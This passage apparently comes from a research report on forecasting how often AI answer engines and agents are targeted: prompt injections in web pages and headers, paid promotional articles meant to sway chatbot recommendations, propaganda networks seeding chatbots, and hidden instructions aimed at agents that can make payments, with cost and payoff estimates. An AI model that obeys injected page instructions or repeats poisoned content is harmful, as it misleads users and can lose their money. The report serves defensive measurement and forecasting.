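These instructions rarely work on current models. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the prompts, presenting each page in four formats. The highest success rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. The two closed models, including GPT-5.4, together followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 trials. These rates are only a rough guide for a seller, because the prompts covered all the purposes in the table and the models were writing summaries, not product recommendations. Still, 17.5% of answers cited Liu and colleagues' ordinary articles, so a seller comparing the two methods would have little reason to prefer injection.

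Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, attempts to keep AI agents out, and promotional prompts, some of which seemed to come from automated SEO software. It found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, mostly crude experiments by individual website owners.

Google reports that its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This doesn't show that commercial manipulation grew, because the examples Google labels malicious are theft and destruction, and it lists SEO separately. Google also gives no counts, which matters because the increase could easily be chance if it was from 25 pages to 33 rather than from 2,500 to 3,300.

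Google expects more of these attacks because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets (G is rising) and automation is making attacks cheaper (c is falling). The prediction is reasonable, but the scan did not test it, because Google did not compare sites or topics where attackers have more to gain with those where they have less.

Security companies find more crime because they look for it. Palo Alto Networks' *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes web pages that the company's security products had detected. One impersonated a betting platform and presented itself to AI systems as the official site. Another hid text in a scam advertisement to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, though the company knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled a deployed advertisement reviewer. Others tried to make AI agents pay for something. The people behind these pages clearly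 wanted money, but the most common aim in the collection, at 28.6%, was to make the AI system produce irrelevant output. Palo Alto Networks doesn't give the total number of cases, so its percentages can't be converted into attack pressure.

### The Chinese trade in paid articles

Most GEO would escape all these searches, because a flattering article doesn't need to contain an instruction. Journalists at the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV investigated this trade for their annual consumer-rights programme on 15 March 2026. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, describes their demonstration:

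1. At CCTV's request, an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on an ordinary shopping site.
2. The insider invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, and used the program to write and publish reviews by fictional customers and experts.
3. Within hours, a popular chatbot recommended the wristband.
4. Three days later, several others did too.

*When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (The Star, 2026) reports that the chatbot repeated even absurd claims, such as "quantum-entanglement sensors". The Apollo-9, like Burke's deodorant, shows that manipulation can be easy, but not how common it is. The broadcaster's investigation also found real companies publishing promotional articles in bulk to influence AI answers, according to *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026).

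The best evidence on how common it is comes from a network that Tang and colleagues described in November 2026. They ordered articles for a fictitious company and started with two accounts that published them. They then searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients as these two, and kept those that posted in a coordinated way. They found 1,985 accounts, which had published 466,357 promotional articles on three platforms between 2019 and October 2026.

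That is more than 300 times the number of prompts in Khodayari and colleagues' reputation category. The two counts are not very comparable, since one covers years of articles by a single network and the other covers half of one edition of a web archive. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that sellers mostly try to influence AI systems with ordinary marketing text. A forecaster who counted only injected instructions would miss nearly all of these attempts.

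The network's promotional articles on Bilibili, the platform with the most complete data, increased 2.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. Most of the increase came from new accounts, as the number active in a year rose from 349 to 850 while articles per account rose only from 54 to 62. Chinese assistants were adding web search at about this time, so the growth fits the idea that attempts increase when there is more to gain. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers could see only accounts that still existed in 2026. If many accounts active in 2024 had disappeared by then, the real growth was smaller.

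The number of accounts in the network publishing promotional articles each month did not fall after the CCTV programme, but the articles' titles changed. Titles that promised a ranking, such as a "top ten", fell from 50% of promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles that asked a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Anyone who measured attack pressure by counting rankings would have recorded a steep fall. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was avoiding attention or its clients wanted something different.

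Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), published in June, reported that the publicity had made more people aware that they could buy such services. Sellers had also changed their language, and firms that used to offer to influence AI answers now offered "source management" and more accurate "brand cognition".

Tang and colleagues identified 320 small clients, and 96% of the articles for them promoted ordinary goods and services. Earlier studies of spam in Chinese search results found that at most 22% promoted ordinary goods and services, while much of the rest promoted gambling, fake certificates and other illegal trades. This suggests that GEO attracts businesses that would not have bought search spam. But those studies counted different things, and illegal sellers may use other networks.

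GEO firms were among the clients. Since 2025, the network has published 2,628 articles that advertise GEO services. When Tang and colleagues asked AI assistants which GEO firms were good, 21 of the 25 answers named at least one firm that the network promotes.

### Peptide sellers on Reddit

In the United States, sellers also post on forums that answer engines often cite, such as Reddit. GEO firms then track how often each engine mentions the client, as Wen and colleagues explain.

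In spring 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some companies sell them in a legal grey market for fitness or longevity. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the moderators blamed companies that were posting covertly so that chatbots would pick up the text.

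This case fits the hypothesis well because demand for peptides was rising fast and sellers in a grey market may find it hard to advertise openly, which makes an unpaid recommendation more valuable. But the moderators published no count, and they also blamed a sharp rise in genuine interest in peptides and many AI-written posts. Moderators often can't tell whether a seller, a customer or a chatbot wrote an enthusiastic post about a peptide.

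### Do the industries match the money?

The table compares the industries in the three main counts with an American agency's estimate of what advertisers pay for a click in ChatGPT.

| Field | Estimated price per click | Microsoft's 31 companies | Tang and colleagues' articles for small clients | Khodayari and colleagues' hosts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | $8 to $25 | Included | 14% | Low rate for banking |
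| Legal services | $8 to $25 | Included | Under 1% | Not singled out |
| Business software | $8 to $25 | Included | No separate figure | Not singled out |
| Shopping and consumer goods | $3 to $5 | Not among the examples | 36% | High rate for shopping |
| Health | No estimate | Included | 17% | Not singled out |

Microsoft's list includes all three of the expensive fields, which seems to support the hypothesis, but it also includes recipe sites, which usually earn very little per visitor. Their inclusion makes sense if installing a free plugin costs almost nothing. The list also covers only 31 companies in 14 industries, or about two per industry, so adding a bank or removing a law firm could change any ranking.

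The Chinese data point the other way, with consumer goods far ahead of finance and law. But these percentages don't account for how many companies each field has, so they could support either conclusion about whether manipulation follows the money. The network had 89 small clients in consumer goods and 50 in finance. If China had equal numbers of small companies in the two fields, a consumer company would be 1.8 times as likely as a finance company to be a client. If it had ten times as many small consumer companies, a finance company would be 5.6 times as likely.

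Comparing articles per client shows whether existing clients buy more in fields with higher click prices, without requiring the number of companies in each field. On average, finance clients have about 30% fewer articles each than consumer clients, and education clients have about a third more. This is evidence against a simple link between click prices and articles bought, but it isn't strong. A few large clients can move these averages, and one test-preparation company had 1,724 articles. The click prices are also American, and the fields may rank differently by Chinese prices.

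The industry shares cover only a small part of the network's work, because only 11% of its articles name an identified client in the title and the researchers excluded the major brands among those clients. They also excluded 345 accounts that mainly published press releases for car makers. The car industry therefore accounts for almost none of the articles in the comparison, although about one account in six worked mostly for it.

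Khodayari and colleagues calculated the rate of injections for each type of website and found high rates for shopping, job listings, web hosting and phone services, and low rates for banking and air travel. They suggest that sites with an economic motive are more likely to have injections. However, the rates include every kind of injection, and only about a tenth of those were commercial. Job listings may rank high because employers put traps in their advertisements to catch applicants who use bots. Banks may have a low rate because they control their websites more tightly, as the researchers think, or because they don't want to risk their reputations, like the large hotel owners in Mayzlin and colleagues' study.

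These rates also describe the sites where the text appears, but a forecast has to predict which queries the text is meant to influence. An article about mortgages can appear on a news portal, and most of Tang and colleagues' articles are on general platforms. Sorting attempts by host would classify all of these as "media".

Profit margins may be a better guide than click prices. Wang Dingtao, who works for a Chinese digital marketing association, told Beijing Youth Daily that makers of health products, physiotherapy products, household devices and cosmetics are especially keen to buy GEO because their margins are high and their industries have few settled standards. Health and beauty products account for 30% of the articles for Tang and colleagues' small clients, and the peptide sellers also fit this description. But Wang gave no figures, and none of these studies measured margins.

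Wang also offered another explanation, that many buyers are lesser-known brands that can't afford to advertise on large platforms. If so, a high CPC could increase manipulation either because it signals that customers are valuable or because it prices small sellers out of advertising and leaves GEO as the cheaper option. In the first case, large companies should buy GEO for expensive queries too, while in the second, the buyers should be mostly small companies. Tang and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these, because they found accounts by searching for rare brand names and skipped the well-known ones.

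## How would a forecast of attack pressure be built and tested?

A forecaster would write down how many manipulation attempts they expect each class of query to attract next quarter before counting them. The people who counted attempts in 2026 looked for a link with money only after they had the counts.

Nobody seems to have published a forecast like this for AI systems. Google expects prompt injection to grow but doesn't predict by how much. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) gives the cost and profit of one kind of attack but doesn't estimate how many people will try it. The attack targets AI agents that read a news feed and trade shares for their owners. A false story costs less than a cent to write and can make an agent place orders for $16,000 to $17,000 of shares. An attacker who trades first gains about $10 per agent, so a story that fools 1,000 agents is worth about $10,000.

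The closest complete method comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which estimated how much AI helps people attack ordinary computer systems, rather than how much people attack AI systems. The researchers multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Nine security experts gave estimates and ranges for one scenario, and the researchers used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale. A simulation then drew values from those ranges many times to produce a distribution of total harm.

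Attack pressure is the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker. The experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed much more about how AI would change quantities like these than about how it would change probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact results.

### The procedure

A forecast of attacks on an answer engine could use the same multiplication, with market prices helping to estimate how many people will attack:

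1. Divide the system's use into classes, such as requests for an injury lawyer or orders placed by a shopping agent, and write down what counts as an attempt.
2. For each class, estimate the gain from a success (G), the chance of success (p), the cost of an attempt (c) and the expected penalty.
3. Estimate how many sellers could make a profit, given that each new one takes part of the gain from the others.
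4. Estimate how many of those sellers will have noticed the opportunity by the quarter in question.
5. Combine the estimates into a range of attempts for each class.

Choosing the classes is hard. "Deodorant" is too broad, because Burke's invented brand won narrow questions about skin irritation but never appeared for "best deodorant", so p varies widely within the class. But if the forecaster uses thousands of classes, most will have so few attempts that nobody could tell a correct forecast from a wrong one.

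### Three classes at $200 an attempt

The attacker's expected payoff is

p × G − c − expected penalty

The table uses invented figures and assumes that each attempt costs $200 and carries no penalty. An attempt is one seller's campaign on one query for one quarter.

| Class | Gain from a success | Chance of success | Expected gain | Payoff | Payoff if the chance doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
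| Injury lawyers | $20,000 | 5% | $1,000 | $800 | $1,800 |
| Diet supplements | $4,000 | 20% | $800 | $600 | $1,400 |
| Toasters | $300 | 30% | $90 | −$110 | −$20 |

If the chance of success doubles in every class, the order stays the same. But if it doubles only for supplements, perhaps because a new style of fake clinical evidence works well on the latest model, supplements rise to $1,400 and overtake lawyers at $800. Advertising prices would not reflect this change, because nothing about the customers has changed.

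Toaster sellers would lose money on an attack even if the chance doubled. An attack becomes profitable for them once an attempt costs less than $90. Some attempts already cost less than that. Liu and colleagues paid $14 for a package of posts, and at that price a toaster seller would make $76. Costs vary between sellers, so a forecaster should estimate what share of them can attack for less than $90 instead of ruling out the whole class.

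Penalties can also change the order of payoffs. A lawyer can lose their licence, while a supplement seller can often start again under another name. If a law firm has a 1% chance of a disciplinary case that would cost it $50,000, its expected penalty is $500 and its payoff falls to $300, half that of the supplement seller.

### From payoff to number of attempts

A payoff of $800 means that somebody should attack, but it doesn't determine how many people will. Suppose that sellers who attack the same query split the expected gain equally. With m of them, each expects p × G/m, and new sellers keep joining until that falls to the cost of an attempt. This happens when

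m = p × G/c

With no penalty, the lawyers' query attracts five attempts, the supplement query attracts four and the toaster query attracts none.

The number of queries then matters more than the payoff. People want an injury lawyer in their own city, so each of the 300 cities offers a separate prize, and together they attract 1,500 attempts. Supplement sellers would make only 200 attempts if they competed nationally over 50 queries. The disciplinary penalty would have a large effect here too, cutting law firms' attempts to 300. It raises the expected cost of an attempt from $200 to $700, which makes trying worthwhile for only one firm per city.

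Assuming that entrants split the full prize equally probably overstates what each would gain. In Chu and Hou's experiment, three optimising brands together won only 45% of recommendations, compared with 80% for a brand that optimised alone. When competition shrinks the total prize like this, fewer rivals should enter. A small city may also have only two law firms that want this kind of work, even if the formula predicts more entrants.

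Sellers also take time to learn of an opportunity. If 30% of those who haven't yet heard of it do so each quarter, the 1,500 attempts on lawyers become 450 in the first quarter, 765 in the second and about 985 in the third. A forecaster who ignored the delay would overestimate attempts in the first quarter by a factor of about three, even with perfect estimates of everything else.

The range comes from the uncertainty in each estimate. Without a penalty, the long-run total is the number of queries times p × G/c. Suppose the forecaster is 90% sure that each of these four inputs is between half and double its estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90% range for the total runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times it, or from 375 to 6,000 attempts. But the errors may be related, for example if the forecaster took every input from companies that sell GEO.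 If all four inputs were off by a factor of two and every error pushed the total the same way, the total would be off by a factor of 16.

### What the history of SEO can calibrate

The history of search manipulation suggests that growth of 10% to 30% a quarter is a rough but reasonable starting assumption for a forecaster with no better data. From late 2010 to late 2012, the share of drug-search results that redirected to illegal pharmacies grew by about 9% a quarter, and the number of hacked sites behind them grew by about 19%. More recently, the output of the Bilibili network studied by Tang and colleagues grew by the equivalent of 29% a quarter, and the number of malicious injections Google found rose 32% in about one quarter.

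Even the long pharmacy series is less uniform than those percentages suggest, because Leontiadis and colleagues had to join several sets of data. After Google restricted access in late 2011, they could collect only 16 to 32 results per search instead of 64, and run an average of 64 searches a day instead of 218. In April 2012 they improved their crawler to recognise redirects that relied on cookies. The share of redirecting pages peaked later that year, so the better crawler may account for some of the growth.

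The pharmacy case also gives a rough estimate of how long attackers take to respond. The pharmacies' redirecting pages were rising again about three months after Google changed its ranking in February 2011, and the people behind them already knew how to manipulate search results. Sellers who have never tried to manipulate an AI system will probably take longer, because they first have to learn that it is possible.

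Responses to ranking changes are harder to carry over. The same change hit advertising sites hard but barely affected the pharmacies, possibly because the pharmacies had few other ways to reach customers. Google once paid $500 million to settle a case over advertisements it had accepted from unlicensed pharmacies, and it now tries to stop such pharmacies from advertising. A seller who can't buy advertising has more reason to keep trying for unpaid placement, so a forecaster might expect a new defence to discourage toaster sellers more than sellers of grey-market peptides.

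Past data can't show how many people will attack at today's prices. Wang, Der and colleagues (2014), in *Search + Seizure*, traced eight months of search spam for counterfeit luxury goods to 52 campaigns, while Tang and colleagues identified 320 small clients of a single GEO network. Hacking a university's website took skill and was a crime, but any small business can order a batch of articles. The old data also leave out most failed attempts.

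### Counting the attempts

Testing the forecast requires counting attack attempts the same way every quarter. Repeated web crawls are the obvious method, but small changes in procedure can look like changes in attack pressure. Khodayari and colleagues found 31,206 matches for their list of phrases and confirmed only about half as injections. If reviewers were slightly stricter in the next crawl, the count would fall even if attackers behaved the same way.

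A crawler also has to save HTTP headers, which servers send with a page but browsers don't display. About half of the injections (7,887) were in headers, so a crawl that kept only the readable text would miss them. A crawl every three months would miss many attempts that appeared and disappeared between crawls. When the researchers reopened the pages in January 2026, they could no longer find about a third of the injections that had been in ordinary page elements in the earlier data.

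Counting hosts instead of pages works well when one company controls the website, but on a job board each advertisement may have a different author. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,124 injections in third-party content such as job postings, on 2,058 pages but only 25 hosts, so counting hosts would miss most of the people involved.

The three sources barely overlapped. Common Crawl found 285 hosts, Censys 1,700 and Shodan 155, and 2,042 of these 2,140 were distinct. Biologists use the overlap between samples to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and a forecaster could estimate the number of unseen attackers the same way. If one method finds 200 attackers, another finds 100, and 20 are on both lists, the first method has found 20 of the second's 100. That suggests it has found about a fifth of all attackers, so the total is around 1,000. This works only if the methods search the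 same population independently. Common Crawl follows links while Censys and Shodan scan machines, so their small overlap may mean only that they look in different places.

Decoy pages can record attempts that crawls miss. Computer security has long used honeypots, machines that look vulnerable so that attackers will try to break in. For answer engines, a decoy could be a small forum that accepts posts about products. Its owner would see every promotional post, including the kind that moderators elsewhere delete before a crawler arrives. Automated attackers find honeypots because they try every machine they can reach, but a good GEO firm chooses sites that answer engines already cite, so a new forum with no readers would attract mostly crude spam. If the owner made it popular enough to interest a GEO firm, answer engines might start repeating the spam to real users.

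Phrase searches also miss most GEO. The company that runs the answer engine can count it best, because it can record every page the engine retrieved for a query, including pages that had no effect on the answer. Reviewers could then read a random sample of pages from each class every quarter and classify them by a fixed rule.

### A working forecast in software security

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a publicly listed software flaw in the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of security professionals, publishes new scores every day. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues describe how they built and tested the third version of EPSS.

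The attack data behind EPSS came from network sensors and honeypots around the world. Any recorded attempt counted, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw, so EPSS predicts something very close to attack pressure, though it predicts only whether there will be any attempt, not how many. Over six and a half years, the sensors recorded attempts on 12,243 of 192,035 listed flaws, or 6.4%.

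To test the model, the researchers trained it on data up to the end of October 2022 and scored every flaw using only what was known on 1 December. They then compared the scores with the attempts to exploit them that sensors recorded over the next 30 days. The table compares EPSS with simpler ways of choosing which flaws to fix.

| Which flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Share of these that attackers tried | Share of all attacked flaws included |
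| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPSS score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| Severity score of 9.7 or more out of 10 | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| On the US government's list of exploited flaws | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |
| Included in Metasploit, a toolkit for testing attacks | About 1% | 60.5% | 14.9% |

A flaw's severity score was a very poor predictor of whether it would be attacked. To fix 82% of the attacked flaws, a company that relied on severity would have had to fix about 110,000 flaws in total, compared with just under 14,000 if it had used EPSS.

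The probabilities themselves were also fairly accurate. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.0162. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for an attempt, 0 for none), so lower is better. A low score is easier to get when attempts are rare. Attackers tried nearly 8,000 flaws that month, about 4% of the total, so a forecast of 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04. EPSS's error was roughly 60% lower than that.

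Later versions of EPSS show why forecasts should be compared on the same test data. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version scored 0.633 on data from May 2026 and the fourth scored 0.514, where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect forecast gets 1. The third version had scored 0.78 on what appears to be the same measure, but it probably wasn't better. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* explains that the fourth version began to count more kinds of attack, including malware activity, so the third version's score came from a different test.

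EPSS had much better data than a forecaster of AI manipulation could get today. The third version drew on 6.4 million records, each showing that a flaw was under attack on a given day. Every flaw has an official number, but nobody keeps a similar list of the answers that sellers want to change. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, model or code. Outsiders can check the published scores against later attacks, but they can't reproduce them.

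EPSS is good evidence that people can forecast attempts, but not that they can do so from market prices, because none of its 1,477 inputs is an estimate of what an attacker would earn. The closest are published attack code, which makes an attempt easier, and the name of the software's maker, which the researchers included because they suspected that widely used products attract more attacks.

### What the forecast has to beat

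FIRST also forecasts how many new flaws will enter the public list each year, and its 2026 forecast shows why the exact prediction has to be on record. In February, it predicted a median of 59,427, with a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, gives the February forecast as 43,757 and reports that the total was running 46% ahead of the forecast by the end of April. The revised projection of 65,632 is 50% above Gamblin's figure but only 10% above the magazine's median, so whether the forecast was badly wrong or quite good depends on which number one takes to be the forecast.

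Gamblin attributes nearly all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly expanded their cataloguing, but the 4,300 extra entries credited to them are only about two-thirds of it. Many of these entries were for flaws that were already known. A count of manipulation attempts could jump in the same way if researchers added more phrases to their search or a security company installed more sensors.

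A forecast can also be close and still be overconfident. FIRST's forecast for 2025 was off by only 7.48%, yet the total reached the top of the forecast range on the last day of the year, as Computer Weekly reported. FIRST has since allowed its ranges to extend further on one side than the other, which suits counts that can rise a lot but can't fall below zero.

Forecasters need a score that rewards accuracy without encouraging ranges that are too wide. One standard score for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the true count falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose one forecaster predicts 200 to 1,000 attempts and another predicts 100 to 1,600. If the count is 600, they score 800 and 1,500, so the first forecaster does better. If the count is 1,100, the first forecaster's score rises to 2,800 while the second's stays at 1,500, so the second does better.

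The simplest baseline is last quarter's count. It includes every influence on attackers that hasn't changed, whether or not the forecaster knows about it, so it is often hard to beat. It fails when attempts come in bursts. Of the archived pages that Khodayari and colleagues could find, 65.8% already had an injection a year before October 2025, 77.3% six months before and 93.1% three months before. So about 16% of the pages gained one between April and July, but only about 7% did between July and October. A forecaster who expected the second quarter to repeat the first would have predicted more than twice as many arrivals as there were. (These figures leave out pages that had dropped their injections by October, and a few large websites could have caused the burst.)

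Other baselines should include the growth rate over the past year and the number of questions people ask in each class. The second matters because popular subjects attract more advertisers and more manipulators, so a forecast based on prices might succeed only because prices reflect popularity.

The most informative test of the economic hypothesis would compare two versions of the same forecast. Both would use past counts and query volumes, but only one would add estimates of G, p and c. If that version were more accurate in 15 of 20 classes, the probability of doing that well by luck would be about 2%, assuming the classes were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because one popular GEO tool can raise attempts in many classes at once, so the test should run for several quarters. A third version that added only advertising prices (CPC) would show whether they improve the forecast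 by themselves or whether the forecaster also needs to know how easily each answer can be changed.

The forecast will also affect the number of attempts. If a company expects 450 attempts on its lawyer queries and strengthens its defences there, sellers may give up and the count may be only 150. The forecaster should therefore state in advance which defences the numbers assume. The company could also randomly choose some query classes where a successful attack would do little harm, leave their defences unchanged for a quarter, and score the forecast on those classes.

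## Which attacks would a forecast based on money miss?

A forecast based on market prices assumes that attackers want customers, so it could miss those who want to influence an election, ruin a rival, amuse themselves or empty the user's bank account. The price of a click is little help in predicting these attacks.

### The Pravda network

The best-documented political case is Pravda, a network of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages, mostly from Telegram channels. ISD's *Link by link* counts more than 5.8 million articles on 87 sites since 2014. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counts nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025 alone, or about 17,000 articles a day. The two counts probably cover different dates and define a site differently.

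Hardly anyone reads the Pravda sites. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Such a site would earn about $5 a day at half a cent per banner view, the rate that Moore and colleagues used for trending searches. A forecaster who looked only at advertising income would not have expected anyone to run one.

The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the Pravda network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. The network could reach chatbots through web search or training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined the training data route and found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. The network was already publishing before the increase, and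 the crawler had probably begun to rate its main site more highly. Someone who used Common Crawl to count attempted attacks would therefore have mistaken a change in the crawler for a thousandfold increase in attacks.

Getting into Common Crawl's archive doesn't guarantee any effect on a model. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, the first sentence of propaganda articles to see if it would reproduce the rest. It completed an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but the researchers could not get it to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda this way because most of its articles are newer than the model's training data. A Chinese network failed because its pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive had saved empty pages.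 No estimate of G, the attacker's gain, would have predicted which of these operations worked.

### How often do chatbots repeat propaganda?

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of their answers, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously*. A month later, academic researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Their paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reports that only 5% of the answers supported a false claim and 8% cited Pravda. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

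Their own explanation is "data voids", topics that reputable sources have barely covered. Nearly all the citations of Pravda came in answers to very specific questions that matched its stories. Burke's deodorant likewise won only narrow questions. Data voids explain why some attempts succeed, but they are not evidence that nobody is trying. A network that publishes 17,000 articles a day will fill many voids, whether or not its operators intend it to.

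The choice of questions also explains most of the gap between the newest results. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the share was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

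GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test that used only data voids. One question asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, as Russian state media had falsely reported. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, including answers that then warned the reader about the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated a claim (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

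Researchers who count citations of sources that hostile states own or influence, rather than false claims, can get high numbers even when the answers are accurate. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. They found such sources in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian, although the answers were generally factual.

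| Test | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda | Repeating the story | 33.55% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions, some broad and some very specific | Supporting the false claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Generated from Kremlin propaganda | Agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |
| GDI | Data voids only | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
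| GDI | Data voids only | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% and 34% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, asked in Russian | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% |

Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide for someone asking an ordinary question about the war, because their sample is by far the largest and includes such questions. GDI's result is a better guide to what a propagandist can achieve by choosing the topic.

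Data voids also cannot fully explain the Latvian results. The assistants cited hostile sources most often on well-documented topics. Only 1% of these citations were to Pravda, and most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share of hostile sources did not rise before the election, which suggests that the assistants' choice of sources mattered more than any campaign.

There is little evidence that Claude has become more vulnerable to state propaganda. Marchl and colleagues reported in May 2026 that it had. Claude gave false information in response to 5 of 30 prompts about pro-Kremlin claims, compared with 3 of 45 in an audit a year earlier, but chance could easily produce a gap that small.

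### Can a government's budget stand in for a price?

Russia's draft budget for 2026 allocated 146.3 billion rubles to state media, 7% more than in 2025, according to The New Times. Most of this has little to do with AI. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Propaganda worth billions* identifies a narrower item, 731.8 million rubles for promoting pro-Kremlin content on the internet, equal to about 0.5% of the state media allocation.

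The large budget may still be somewhat useful for forecasting, because it pays for RT and the other open state media that chatbots cite far more often than Pravda. But it can't show where the problem will be worst, because the same Russian spending was behind both the 34.6% of answers in Russian and the 4.0% in Latvian.

Israel's contract with the consultancy Clock Tower X is a closer substitute because it mentions chatbots. It pays for websites that "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract was filed with the Justice Department, as American law requires of companies that do political work for foreign governments. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that Israel first paid $1.5 million a month and later a lump sum of $6 million, plus $3 million for advertising. The firm also had to deliver at least 50 million advertising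 views a month. If the whole monthly $1.5 million had gone on those views, they would have cost $30 per thousand, which is within the range that OpenAI has charged for advertisements in ChatGPT.

This spending has had mixed results. The Examiner's reporters couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites. But in a test Drop Site News published in July 2026, Perplexity used one of the sites as its top source on American military cooperation with Israel, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026).

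Even an exact budget is hard to convert into a number of attempts. At the $1.08 per post that Liu and colleagues paid a GEO vendor, Pravda's 6.3 million articles would have cost about $6.8 million, and automated copying is probably much cheaper. Clock Tower X received a similar sum, and its sites published hundreds of pages of articles in the first weeks of the war in Iran. Its contract covered other work too, but the two operations clearly produce vastly different amounts of text per dollar. Covert operations like Pravda also don't file their contracts with the Justice Department, so their budgets are harder to find.

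### Sabotage and vandalism

Sabotage of a rival usually has a commercial motive, but CPC is a poor measure of it. The saboteur gains only the customers who switch to them from the rival. Suppose false claims about a hotel make it lose 100 bookings, each worth $40 in profit. The only other hotel in town could gain $4,000, but if there were nine others and the guests spread out evenly, each would gain about $444. A high CPC usually requires several bidders, while sabotage should be most attractive in markets with few sellers. This fits Mayzlin and colleagues' finding that hotels seemed to post fake negative reviews of their close neighbours.

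A better substitute for the price would be the profit on a sale multiplied by the share of the rival's lost customers that the saboteur can expect to win. For a company with traded shares, it could be what a short seller would earn if the shares fell. Neither measure would predict sabotage by a former employee with a grudge.

A forecast based on money would miss attacks by people who aren't trying to earn anything, such as vandals and website owners who plant disruptive prompts to keep AI systems away. For these attacks, the forecaster has to work from the cost of an attempt and the number of people annoyed enough to make one. A possible proxy for that number is how many websites use robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit, to ask AI crawlers to stay out. This measures how many owners object, but most of them will never write a hostile prompt.

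### Theft through agents

An AI agent that can pay for things or is logged in to the user's accounts is worth more to a thief than a commission. The thief's gain depends on how much the agent can spend before somebody notices and how much of that money the thief can keep.

Suppose 2,000 such agents read a page in a month, and a thief can take $300 from each agent that obeys an instruction hidden there. The thief keeps half after the cost of moving the money. If every agent obeyed, the thief would keep $300,000, so a page that costs $60 to set up has a deterrence threshold of 0.02%. The two closed models in Khodayari and colleagues' tests obeyed about 0.6% of the time when summarising pages, which is 30 times that threshold. Real thefts could succeed much less often, because a payment may need the user's approval. But a success rate that would deter most sellers could still be very profitable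 for a thief.

A page's subject affects this calculation only through the number and kind of agents that read it. A cake recipe could work as well as a page about mortgages and may be easier to get into the search results. A forecast based on CPC could therefore direct defenders to the wrong pages, as it would have for malware in trending searches.

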